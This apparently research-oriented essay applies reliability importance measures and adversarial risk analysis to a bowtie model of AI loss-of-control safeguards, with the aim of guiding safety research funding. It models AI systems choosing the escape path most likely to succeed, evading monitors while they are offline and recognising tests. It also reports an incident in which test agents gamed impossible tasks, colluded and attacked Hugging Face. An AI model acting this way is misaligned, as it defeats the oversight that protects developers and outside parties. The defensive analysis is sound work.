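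At a threshold of 14%, four of the 11 safeguards in the bowtie model have no decision worth: containment controls, the hardware failsafe, the kill switches and the oversight protocols. At 20%, only compute controls have any (own calculations). A government deciding on deployment with the 20% threshold could skip studying the others individually. Borgonovo and Cillo limit the measure to yes-or-no decisions like this one.

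### SaferAI's proposal for directing evaluations

Murray and colleagues propose using SaferAI's risk models to decide which AI evaluations to run. They argue for prioritising experiments with the highest value of information, and suggest two ways to find them. The first is a sensitivity analysis to identify the input whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper bound on the risk. The second is to look for the disagreements between experts that affect the result most. They expect this to initially favour quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack because these, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

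The ranges come from expert elicitation. A program runs the model many times, taking all the inputs for each run from one expert so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. Murray and colleagues treat all the resulting spread as lack of knowledge. They mention a two-level simulation that would model chance separately, but leave it out for simplicity.

SaferAI wants experiments that "could most increase or decrease the uncertainty around the risk". This criterion is closer to uncertainty importance than to the value of information, because it does not mention a decision. Suppose one expert thinks interpretability fails 10% of the time and another thinks 90%. The calculated risk almost doubles between the first estimate and the second, so an experiment to settle the disagreement would be near the top of SaferAI's list. But if the acceptable risk is 20%, both experts would still advise deployment,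 because both calculated risks are below that limit.

In theory, the gap would be easy to close. Murray and colleagues also want to use their models to set risk thresholds and inform decisions about whether to deploy. A threshold and the experts' ranges would be enough to calculate the value of learning each input. They already reason this way in one respect. Estimating a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so for cyber attacks Murray and colleagues do not ask how much AI would raise a probability that is already above 85%.

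Any such calculation depends on the experts' ranges. There is some evidence that experts know enough about cyber attacks to give useful ranges. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. But this was only one person, in a field with many past incidents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which has a co-author at SaferAI, argues that the approach fails at every stage for loss of control. There are no past catastrophes, there is no established way to divide the scenario into measurable steps, and tests of whether AI systems are inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply the inputs.

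Ranges that are too narrow can make research look worthless. If interpretability fails between 40% and 60% of the time, as the bowtie modellers assume, total risk stays between 11.6% and 13.3%. At a threshold of 14%, learning the exact failure rate would be worth nothing, and learning any other single input exactly would be worth less than 0.01 points (own calculation). The Swiss model gave a similar result, which Straub and colleagues took as reassurance that the model was informative enough. That conclusion would be unwise here because the evidence for the modellers' ranges is so weak. A funder should probably widen the ranges before concluding that nothing is worth learning.

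### Imperfect studies and other people's decisions

No study would reveal exactly how often interpretability fails against a future system. Straub and colleagues also show how to value imperfect evidence by working out what the decision-maker would believe after each possible result. In their flood example, the value of data on past loads rises with the number of observations and approaches, but never exceeds, the value of knowing the underlying parameter.

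A study that is sometimes wrong can be worth much less than one that is always right. Suppose a study of interpretability reports either "usually works" or "usually fails", and is right 80% of the time whichever is true. After a report of "usually fails", the expected risk is 14.5%, only just above the 14% threshold, so the study is worth 0.2 points instead of 0.9. If the study is right 90% of the time, it is worth 0.6 points. If it is right less than about 73% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a report of "usually fails" would not raise the expected risk above the threshold (own calculations). Two weak studies could be worth something together even if neither is worth anything alone, so a funder should not reject a series of experiments just because the first would be inconclusive.

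Another objection is that a funder may not know which decision the research will inform. Few developers or governments have said what probability of losing control they would accept, and a result that looks useless at a threshold of 20% could change the decision at 14%. Basic research may also inform dozens of decisions over many years, most of which nobody can list today, so the value calculated for one decision would be too low. A funder could repeat the calculation for several plausible thresholds and decisions, and give priority to questions that matter for many of them. When even that is impossible, uncertainty importance may be a reasonable substitute, since an input that hardly affects the risk is unlikely to change any decision based on that risk.

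The formula also assumes that whoever learns the answer will act on it. A funder usually pays for the research, but a developer decides whether to deploy, and may be under pressure from competitors, investors and a launch date. If there is a 30% chance that the developer would cancel a deployment after bad news, the interpretability study is worth 0.3 points to the funder, even if its result is perfectly accurate.

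Information can even do harm when the funder and the developer disagree about acceptable risk. The rule that information never has negative value applies only to people who make their own decisions. Suppose the funder would accept a risk of 8% and the developer 12%. At an expected risk of 12.4%, the developer holds back, as the funder wants. If a study then shows that interpretability usually works, the expected risk falls to 9.1% and the developer deploys. By the funder's standard, the study makes the expected outcome 0.5 points worse (own calculation).

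A funder can reduce this problem by asking the developer, before paying for a study, which results would change its plans. If the developer publicly commits to a failure rate above which it would not deploy, the funder has most of what it needs to calculate the study's value. If no result would change the developer's plans, the study may still be worth funding to inform regulators or other developers, but its value then depends on how it would affect their decisions.

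## Can research directions be valued one at a time?

The FVs of the bowtie model's 11 safeguards add up to 2.80, so they can't be separate shares of the total risk, which would add up to at most 1. Even the reductions from perfecting just three safeguards one at a time (scalable alignment, compute controls and governance) add up to about 16 percentage points, more than the total risk of 12.4 points (own calculations).

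The sum is too high because each path's full probability counts towards the FV of every safeguard on it. *Total Order Reliability in PSA* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2010) gives an example with three components, in which the system fails whenever two of them do. Their failure probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their FVs are 0.39, 0.69 and 0.80, which add up to 1.88.

FV can still be used to assess a single safeguard, but a funder who pays for several programmes can't find their combined value by adding their individual scores.

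### Single terms, pair terms and higher terms

When several failure probabilities change together, the change in risk is:

ΔR = Σ BᵢΔqᵢ + Σ JᵢⱼΔqᵢΔqⱼ + Σ JᵢⱼₖΔqᵢΔqⱼΔqₖ + …

The single terms give the effect of each change on its own. The pair terms correct for changes to two safeguards at once, the next terms correct for three, and so on. Borgonovo and Smith prove that the full expression is exact for changes of any size.

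With 11 safeguards there could be 2,047 terms, but most are zero in the bowtie model. Borgonovo shows in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* that if the total risk is the sum of the cut sets' probabilities, two components interact only when some minimal cut set contains both. Only 15 of the 55 pairs of safeguards share a path. Five paths have three safeguards and none has more, so there are 11 single terms, 15 pair terms and 5 triple terms (own count).

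The coefficient Jᵢⱼ is the pair's joint importance. Hong and Lie (1993) introduced the idea in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network* for components that fail independently. Armstrong (1995) extended it in *Joint Reliability-Importance of Components* to components whose failures are statistically dependent. Dependence makes the calculation harder but doesn't change what the sign means. This is helpful for AI safeguards because they may well share causes of failure.

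An analyst can find the joint importance of two safeguards by calculating the total risk four times:

J₁₂ = R(both fail) − R(only 1 fails) − R(only 2 fails) + R(neither fails)

For interpretability and scalable alignment, J = 0.288 − 0.066 − 0.102 + 0.066 = 0.186. That is nearly twice the value for any other pair in the model (own calculation).

A positive J means that each safeguard matters less when the other is reliable. Hong and Lie's original measure has the opposite sign because it is based on the probability that the whole system works, whereas J is calculated here from the total risk that it fails. Two components are usually called substitutes if each becomes less important when the other works, and complements if each becomes more important (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017, *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*). Substitutes therefore have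 a positive J here, and complements a negative one.

### Substitutes: interpretability and scalable alignment

Suppose one programme lowers the failure probability of interpretability from 0.50 to 0.10, and another lowers that of scalable alignment from 0.45 to 0.15 (both improvements are invented). Alone, the interpretability programme removes 0.0837 × 0.40, or 3.3 percentage points of risk, and the alignment programme removes 0.129 × 0.30, or 3.9 points. These sum to 7.2 points, but the pair term, 0.186 × (−0.40) × (−0.30), adds back 2.2, so the two programmes together remove 5.0 points (own calculations).

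This is because both safeguards protect the paths for deceptive alignment and loss of corrigibility. Once interpretability catches most of the failures there, alignment techniques have fewer left to prevent. Funding the interpretability programme therefore reduces the value of the alignment programme from 3.9 points to 1.6. The value of the interpretability programme similarly falls from 3.3 points to 1.1 if the alignment programme is funded.

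This can change which programme a funder should prefer. Suppose a third programme would lower the failure probability of compute controls from 0.40 to 0.20, which would remove 2.9 points, the least of the three. But compute controls share no path with interpretability, so the compute and interpretability programmes would remove 6.2 points together. A funder already committed to interpretability should therefore choose compute controls over alignment if the two cost the same.

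The pair term also adds to total risk when safeguards are lost. Total risk would rise by 4.2 points if interpretability failed completely and by 7.1 points if scalable alignment did. If both failed completely, it would rise by 16.4 points, more than the 11.3-point sum of the separate increases (own calculation). A developer who used the two RAWs to decide whether it could drop both safeguards would underestimate the risk.

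### Complements: detection and correction

Other safeguards work only if several things go right. Suppose one of them has to detect that an AI system is misaligned and then correct it. If detection and correction each succeed 20% of the time, independently, the safeguard works only 4% of the time. Raising either success rate to 80% increases that to 16%, a gain of 12 percentage points, but raising both increases it to 64%, a gain of 60 points.

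Suppose this safeguard protects the paths for deceptive alignment and loss of corrigibility, which carry 4.2 points of risk without it. Better detection alone would remove 0.5 points, and so would better correction alone. Together they would remove 2.5 (own calculation with invented success rates). If a programme had to remove at least 1 point to justify its cost, a funder who assessed the two separately would reject both, even though the pair would be worth funding.

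The bowtie model cannot represent complements as separate safeguards. Its formula multiplies failure probabilities along each path and adds the results, so improving one safeguard never makes another more important. But a single entry may contain complements. For example, "Interpretability and monitoring" has a failure probability of 0.50. Suppose it needs both a tool that detects deception and a company that responds, and each works about 71% of the time. A perfect tool would then lower the failure probability only to 0.29 and remove 1.7 points of risk, while perfecting both would remove 4.2 points (own calculation). An expert who applied an estimate of the tool's potential improvement to the whole entry would overstate the benefit.

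### Measures that include interactions

Most importance measures don't cover the kind of change funders care about. Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Importance measures with finite changes*, divide them into measures for small changes (such as Birnbaum importance), measures for drastic changes (such as RAW), and FV, which describes the present situation. A research programme is more likely to improve a safeguard substantially without perfecting it, while other programmes change other safeguards.

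Zio and Podofillini (2006), in *Accounting for components interactions in the differential importance measure*, took a step towards this by adding pair terms to DIM. Their second-order measure for safeguard i is:

DIMᴵᴵᵢ = (BᵢΔqᵢ + Σ JᵢⱼΔqᵢΔqⱼ) / (all single terms + all pair terms)

The sum in the numerator covers every pair that includes i. In a numerical example, counting interactions changed the ranking. Unlike with ordinary DIM, however, a group's score is not the sum of its members' scores, because each pair term counts in full for both members.

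Stopping at pairs can also mislead when the improvements are large. Suppose a funder adds a corrigibility programme to the interpretability and alignment programmes, and it lowers the failure probability of corrigibility training from 0.60 to 0.30. The three programmes together remove 5.1 points of risk, slightly more than the 5.0 removed by the first two. But the single and pair terms add up to only 4.4 points, as if adding the corrigibility programme had increased the risk. The triple term accounts for the remaining 0.7 points (own calculation).

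Borgonovo's total-order measure avoids this problem by including every term that involves a safeguard. There is no need to calculate the terms separately:

Dᵀᵢ = [R(every change made) − R(every change except i)] / ΔR

This is the share of the overall change that would disappear if safeguard i stayed as it is and everything else changed as planned. Borgonovo and Smith point out that it equals FV in the special case of a change from a system of perfect components to the present one.

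The table compares the two pairs of programmes from the earlier examples (own calculations). In one pair, A is interpretability and B is scalable alignment; in the other, A is detection and B is correction.

| Risk removed | Interpretability and scalable alignment | Detection and correction |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |
| B alone | 3.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Sum of the separate effects | 7.2 points | 1.0 points |
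| Both together | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| A, if B goes ahead anyway | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| B, if A goes ahead anyway | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Total-order measure of A | 22% | 80% |
| Total-order measure of B | 33% | 80% |

The total-order measures add up to 55% for the substitutes and 160% for the complements, so they don't divide the credit for a joint result any better than FV does. They are useful for deciding whether to join or leave an effort that will continue regardless, a choice small funders often face. If large AI companies are going to improve alignment techniques anyway, the interpretability programme is worth 1.1 points to a small funder rather than 3.3.

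### The lunar mission study

Borgonovo and Smith used the NASA lunar model to test how much interactions matter in practice. The model covers eight phases, from launch to landing back on Earth, and has about 800 basic events in 150 fault trees. After they discarded the least likely combinations of failures, 393 events remained. They then raised all the probabilities together, by amounts that reflected the uncertainty in each.

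Interactions made up at least 10% of the total effect for 342 of the 393 events. The event with the largest total effect accounted for about 35% of the increase in risk, but only 0.3% when it changed alone. The second-largest accounted for 33%, but 0.6% alone. A chart that changes one input at a time, like the bowtie modellers' sensitivity chart, would have ranked a different event first. Preventing that event's probability from rising would have avoided about 17% of the increase, about half as much as doing the same for the event with the largest total effect.

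They also grouped the events into 15 systems, such as propulsion and life support. The largest contribution came from the interaction between two systems, one of which had little effect by itself. No interaction among three or more systems was significant, so a second-order measure would have been enough at this level. The corrigibility example shows that a second-order measure isn't always enough.

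Interactions can matter even when changes are small. Borgonovo and Smith started with tiny changes and gradually increased them, and interactions passed the 10% mark for some events when the average change in probability was only 0.004. By the same test, the interaction between interpretability and scalable alignment starts to matter when both failure probabilities fall by about 9%, which for interpretability is a fall from 0.50 to about 0.455 (own calculation). Research that achieved less would probably not interest many funders.

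In the lunar study, failure probabilities rose, and interactions made the damage worse. When research instead lowers the failure probabilities of substitutes, interactions make the benefit smaller.

### The cost of calculating and asking

These measures take little computing. For a model with n inputs, finding both the separate and the total effects takes only 2n + 2 runs. The bowtie model would need 24 runs for its 11 safeguards. The lunar model needed 788, which took a few seconds on a personal computer. Finding every interaction among the 15 systems took 32,768 runs and about an hour.

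The calculation is harder when two branches of a fault tree contain the same basic event, because the branches are then not independent. Hong, Koo and Lie's *Computation of joint reliability importance of two gate events* sorts such pairs of branches into three classes and shows how to do the calculation for each class with ordinary fault tree software. This could matter for a research direction that improves a whole group of safeguards.

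Expert judgements take the most effort to obtain, but joint importance can be calculated from the risk model without any extra ones, provided that one programme doesn't affect what another achieves. Research programmes often help each other, though. Suppose interpretability research would lower its safeguard's failure probability from 0.50 to 0.40. Alignment research would lower its own safeguard's from 0.45 to 0.40 if done alone, or to 0.30 with the new interpretability tools. Separately, the interpretability programme would remove 0.8 points of risk and the alignment programme 0.6, but together they would remove 2.5 (own calculation with invented improvements). The programmes would therefore be complements, even though the safeguards are substitutes in the model.

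This effect is limited because the two safeguards cover three paths between them, and those paths carry a total of 5.8 points of risk. The larger programmes in the earlier example could therefore never remove 7.2 points together, however much each increased the other's effect.

To find out how research directions affect one another, a funder would have to ask about combinations. Eight directions form 28 pairs. If experts estimated each pair's effect on two safeguards, with four questions per safeguard and five minutes per question, each expert would need about 19 hours. Asking about each direction separately, and only about its main safeguard, would take less than three hours. Asking how all 255 possible combinations would affect all 11 safeguards would take 935 hours. A more practical method would be to ask researchers which other projects' results would change their own plans, and then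 ask for estimates only for those pairs.

### Pairs that researchers call complementary

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques by the conditions in which each might fail. It calls two of them, debate and representation engineering, complementary. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

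Dung and Mai argue that debate could expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned, but that it might fail if the debaters colluded or if judging an answer were as hard as producing it. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge, but a system that became deceptive early in training might be able to trick it. In their analysis, the two methods share only one failure condition, which is that a model may generalise dangerously from its alignment training.

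By contrast, three techniques that fit easily into current training methods share five of the seven failure conditions. The techniques are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain.

Techniques that fail in different conditions are not complements in the sense of joint importance. If either technique can stop a threat by itself, the two together stop at most the sum of what each stops alone. Suppose each stops half of all cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the second adds nothing. If they fail independently, the second stops another 25% of cases. If they never fail together, it stops another 50%, the same share it would stop alone.

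A technique can still be worth funding because it fails in different conditions from existing safeguards. Dung and Mai recommend often giving such techniques priority over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as those safeguards. In an invented example, an existing safeguard stops 50% of cases. A new technique that stops 80% of cases, including all those the safeguard already stops, would add 30 percentage points. One that stops only the 50% that the safeguard misses would add 50.

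In Dung and Mai's discussion of the "safety tax", political action and certain safety techniques are true complements. The tax is the loss of capability or added expense that a developer would have to accept to use a technique. Two of the seven techniques have the fewest failure conditions but a high tax. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Neither would prevent much harm if developers refused to use it, so Dung and Mai also call for political action to make developers more willing and able to bear the tax.

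Suppose a technique has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, a 10% chance of adoption. Its chance of success is 5%. Technical research that raised the chance of working to 90% would increase the chance of success to 9%, and political work that raised the chance of adoption to 30% would increase it to 15%. Doing both would increase it to 27%, a gain of 22 points, while the separate gains add up to only 14.

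*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines published documents that describe controls such as sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can do, and lists of commands the agent may run without approval. The documents don't specify who writes the rules these controls enforce. Research on stronger sandboxes and work on better rules are complements, because a sandbox that perfectly enforces a bad rule still lets the agent do harm.

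## What if the AI system responds to the safeguards?

A pump's failure probability in a nuclear plant depends on things like wear and maintenance, so when a better valve is installed next to it, an analyst can change the valve's figure and leave the pump's alone. This may not work for an AI system that pursues a goal. If developers make one route to the goal harder, the system may take another, which raises the risk on that second route even though its safeguards haven't changed.

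Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that traditional hazard analysis has done best with systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities. The bowtie model treats AI systems as if they were like this, giving each threat a fixed base probability and each safeguard a fixed failure probability. Both could depend on what the system chooses to do. For example, a monitor that is offline 5% of the time has a failure probability of 0.05 against a random fault, but close to 1 against a system that can tell when the monitor is offline and can wait until then to act.

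To include the choice of path, we can write the risk from AI-driven threats as:

R = A × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ)

Here A is the probability that a system attempts to escape control at all, pᵢ is the probability that it picks path i, and sᵢ is the probability that path i then succeeds. FV, RAW and Birnbaum importance all change the s values and hold the p values fixed. If the system responds, an improvement changes the chance that an attempt succeeds by:

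Σ pᵢ(sᵢ′ − sᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)sᵢ′

The primes mark values after the improvement. The ordinary measures include only the first sum. The second sum is displacement, the effect of attempts moving from one path to another.

### A system that always takes the best path

Multiplying the failure probabilities along each of the bowtie model's five AI-driven paths gives the chance that an attempt on that path succeeds. It is 0.156 for off-switch subversion, 0.135 for deceptive alignment, 0.124 for loss of corrigibility, 0.110 for power seeking and 0.108 for recursive self-improvement (own calculation). Treating these paths as options for the system is a simplification, since a system would acquire deceptive alignment in training rather than choose it. The calculation excludes malicious misuse because a person chooses that path.

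A system that knows these figures will always take the off-switch path, so improving a safeguard that appears only on the other four paths gains nothing. Halving the failure probability of the hardware failsafe lowers the off-switch path's probability of success from 0.156 to 0.078, but the system then switches to deceptive alignment, which still succeeds with probability 0.135. The gain is 0.021. An analyst who assumed that the system would stay on the off-switch path would have predicted a gain of 0.078, but displacement cancels 0.057 of it.

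Most of that improvement to the failsafe is also unnecessary. Lowering its failure probability from 0.65 to 0.56 is enough to bring the off-switch path level with deceptive alignment, and lowering it further has no benefit unless someone also improves the safeguards against deceptive alignment (own calculation).

The FV ranking is a poor guide here. Scalable alignment ranks first by FV and interpretability fourth, yet improving either alone gains nothing. Only improving compute controls, the hardware failsafe, or the kill switches would help, and the last two tie for seventh.

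We can recompute importance by finding the system's best path again after each change. With a perfect failsafe, perfect kill switches or perfect compute controls, the best path would succeed 13.5% of the time instead of 15.6%, so each would remove 13% of the risk. Perfecting any other single safeguard would remove none. For the equivalent of RAW, we assume instead that a safeguard fails completely. If scalable alignment failed, the deceptive alignment path would succeed 30% of the time, nearly twice the present best. Interpretability would score 1.73 on this version of RAW and compute controls 2.50 (own calculations). Alignment techniques are therefore well worth keeping, even though improving them alone would not reduce the risk.

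If the system always takes the best path, safeguards on different paths also become complements, which the original bowtie model does not allow. Halving the failure probability of compute controls alone gains 0.021, and halving that of scalable alignment alone gains nothing. Halving both gains 0.078, because it halves the success rate of the best path (own calculation). Together, these two safeguards cover all five AI-driven paths, which is why prevention sets suit this kind of threat better than a ranking does.

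### A system that chooses imperfectly

A real system would probably not know these probabilities to three decimal places. The table shows by how many percentage points halving one safeguard's failure probability would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, under four assumptions about how the system chooses (own calculations). In the first column, the choices follow the bowtie model's base probabilities and never change. In the second, the system picks each path in proportion to its chance of success. In the third, it picks in proportion to the tenth power of that chance, an invented way to represent a strong but imperfect preference for paths more likely to succeed.

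| Safeguard improved | Fixed choices | Proportional choice | Strong preference | Always the best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and model scaling controls | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Scalable alignment techniques | 3.7 | 2.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 2.6 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Hardware failsafe | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| *Chance of success before any improvement* | *12.6%* | *12.9%* | *14.8%* | *15.6%* |

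The negative values in the third column are correct. At first, the system takes the off-switch path 72% of the time and spends its other attempts on paths that are less likely to succeed. Better alignment techniques make three of those paths so unattractive that it takes the off-switch path 97% of the time, which raises its average success rate. This result depends on the choice rule, and proportional choice does not produce it. Still, it shows that an improvement can increase risk without creating a new hazard, by making the system's decision easier.

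### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about this problem in the years after the September 2001 attacks, when the US Department of Homeland Security adapted methods from nuclear safety to terrorism. In 2006 the department assessed 28 biological agents that terrorists might release, using an event tree in which experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions as well as for the outcomes. The department wanted to group the agents by risk to guide defence spending, much as a funder might use a ranking of safeguards.

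In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body unconnected with the nuclear regulator, reviewed the department's assessment. It argued that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists observe defences and adjust their tactics, whereas the assessment based its probabilities on past events. The committee also objected to how the assessment handled repeated attacks, because every assumption in the model would change after the first attack. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed the problems, some of which were ordinary mathematical errors unrelated to the treatment of terrorists. The committee recommended using other models alongside event trees.

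Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula behind several methods for protecting infrastructure. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. The bowtie model similarly multiplies a base probability by the chance that every safeguard fails.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how the best use of a limited budget depends on the type of risk. A defender facing chance events should concentrate the money on the priority sites where it does the most good, while a defender facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

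In the bowtie model, spreading resources would mean reducing the most likely paths to the same probability of success. To lower a system's best chance of success from 15.6% to 10%, developers would have to cut the probability of the off-switch path by 36%, deceptive alignment by 26%, loss of corrigibility by 19%, power seeking by 9% and recursive self-improvement by 7%. They could make all five cuts by lowering the failure probability of compute controls from 0.40 to 0.256 and that of scalable alignment from 0.45 to 0.333 (own calculation).

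Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010. They assumed that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards. Their view has some merit, because an expert can be uncertain about what a terrorist will do, and a probability is the usual way to express uncertainty.

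Brown and Cox (2011) replied with a series of invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and carries out the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. In another, an attacker with no idea what would work tries whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would turn out to be right.

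Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender does not know. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can save 900,000 of them by concentrating on one target, or 800,000 by covering both. In a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will try A if it would not, which has a 40% chance of happening. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while covering both saves 576,000. If the attacker's research were much less informative, defending only against B would be the better choice.

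Another of their examples concerns historical data. In it, 46% of past A attacks succeeded but only 11% of B attacks did, so A looks like the bigger problem. But elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the B attacks. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Strengthening the defences against A would push both groups towards B, which works better for them. Records of how AI safeguards perform could be misleading in the same way. If only weak models have ever tested a kill switch, its record may be a poor guide to how often it would fail against a strong one.

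Ezell answered that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not refuted any of their examples. They also rejected the suggestion that analysts could account for terrorists' knowledge when estimating the probability of attack. They said this "may be worse than useless" if the attacker knows things the analysts do not.

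The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of a probability. An expert can sensibly say that there is a 20% chance of a particular attack given today's defences. The problem arises when an analyst improves a defence in the model but leaves the 20% unchanged, as happens when calculating FV or RAW. Ezell's approach could avoid this if experts gave a separate probability for every defence under consideration. For the five AI-driven paths and 10 possible improvements, that would mean 50 probabilities in addition to the original five, and Brown and Cox's objection would still apply to each of them.

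### Games and adversarial risk analysis

The simplest alternative is an attacker–defender model. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks a defence accordingly. This calculation gave the gain of 0.021 for the hardware failsafe. One of the National Research Council's proposals adds a third level, in which the defender uses the resources it has bought to limit the damage after the attack. For AI, the levels could be research funding, the system's choice of path, and the developer's response after the system has acted.

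If neither side can see the other's choice, the defender may do better to be unpredictable. Suppose a developer has one audit team that can halve the success rate of whichever path it watches. If the team always watches the off switch and the system knows this, the system's best chance is 13.5%. If the team instead divides its time at random, with 54% on the off switch, 31% on deceptive alignment and 15% on loss of corrigibility, no path offers more than an 11.4% chance (own calculation). This random split is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) analyses a more general version with several kinds of resource that work better at some sites than at others.

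Standard game theory, however, assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options. Rios and Rios Insua object to this assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. Terrorists try to conceal their aims, beliefs and options, and nobody can simply read an AI system's aims from its code.

Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption. It supports only the defender, who treats the attacker's choice as uncertain but derives its probability from a model of the attacker's decision:

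1. The defender describes the attacker's options and what the attacker might want.
2. The defender puts probability distributions on the attacker's preferences and on the attacker's beliefs about what would succeed.
3. A program draws one set of preferences and beliefs at random, finds the attack that would then look best, and repeats this many times.
4. The share of draws in which each attack looks best becomes its probability.

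In an example by Rios and Rios Insua, the US government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. It thinks an attempted hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. Given the example's values for the outcomes, marshals are the better choice if the chance of an attempt is above about 31% (own calculation). The decision depends on a probability that the government has to derive from its beliefs about the terrorists.

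This can lead to a regress, because the terrorists' choice depends on what they expect the government to do, which depends on what they think the government expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add, put a vague distribution on whatever remains, and check that the answer is not too sensitive to it. If the attacker can see the defence before acting, this particular regress does not arise.

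An improved safeguard can lower or raise the chance of a successful attempt, depending on whether the AI system knows about the improvement. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the system would judge the five paths correctly and a 40% chance that it would overrate deception, putting that path's probability of success at 0.17 instead of 0.135. An attempt would then succeed 14.8% of the time on average. If research halves the failure probability of scalable alignment and the system does not know, the figure falls to 12.1%. If the system does know, it will take the off-switch path whether or not it would have overrated deception, and the figure rises to 15.6% (own calculation). This is a concern for published research, because AI developers train their models on public text.

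Publicity can also help the defender. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about defences may deter an attack, an effect that has no equivalent in pump failures. Suppose a visible improvement to the hardware failsafe would lower a system's best chance of escape to 13.5%. If the system would attempt to escape only with a chance above 14%, the improvement would prevent the attempt, and the calculated gain of 0.021 would be much too low.

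Brown and Cox also suggest robust optimisation for defenders who cannot model the attacker. The defender considers every set of attack probabilities consistent with what they know and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. For a funder who knows nothing about how an AI system would choose its path, the worst case is that it always chooses the best one. The funder can therefore base the calculation on this assumption without believing that AI systems are such good strategists, but doing so may lead them to neglect research that would help against more ordinary failures.

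### Evidence on strategic behaviour

The strongest recent evidence that AI systems respond to safeguards comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 later took part in the attack. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

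The agents' plans depended heavily on what they believed about the safeguards. They expected the scoring system to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, so they put much effort into getting past this check. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. In the terms used above, a safeguard displaced them onto a path that led to an outside company.

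But METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully much earlier and with far less work. A game-theoretic model with common knowledge would have wrongly predicted that they would. Adversarial risk analysis fits the incident better because it allows an attacker to respond sensibly to a mistaken belief. METR's account is limited, however, because the investigators relied on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and their data did not include all of the activity.

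Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by miclchen in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, says that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A model could behave differently without planning to, if it learned in training to be more careful in situations that look like tests. Either way, the failure probability developers measure in tests could be too low.

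Suppose red-team testing and audits miss half of misbehaving systems when the systems do not recognise the tests. Suppose also that systems recognise 60% of tests and behave well in them. The probability that testing and audits fail is then 0.80 instead of 0.50. Power seeking would succeed 17.6% of the time and replace off-switch subversion as the best path. Improving the hardware failsafe would gain nothing, while improving the audits would gain up to 2.0 percentage points (own calculation with invented inputs).

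### If present models are more erratic than strategic

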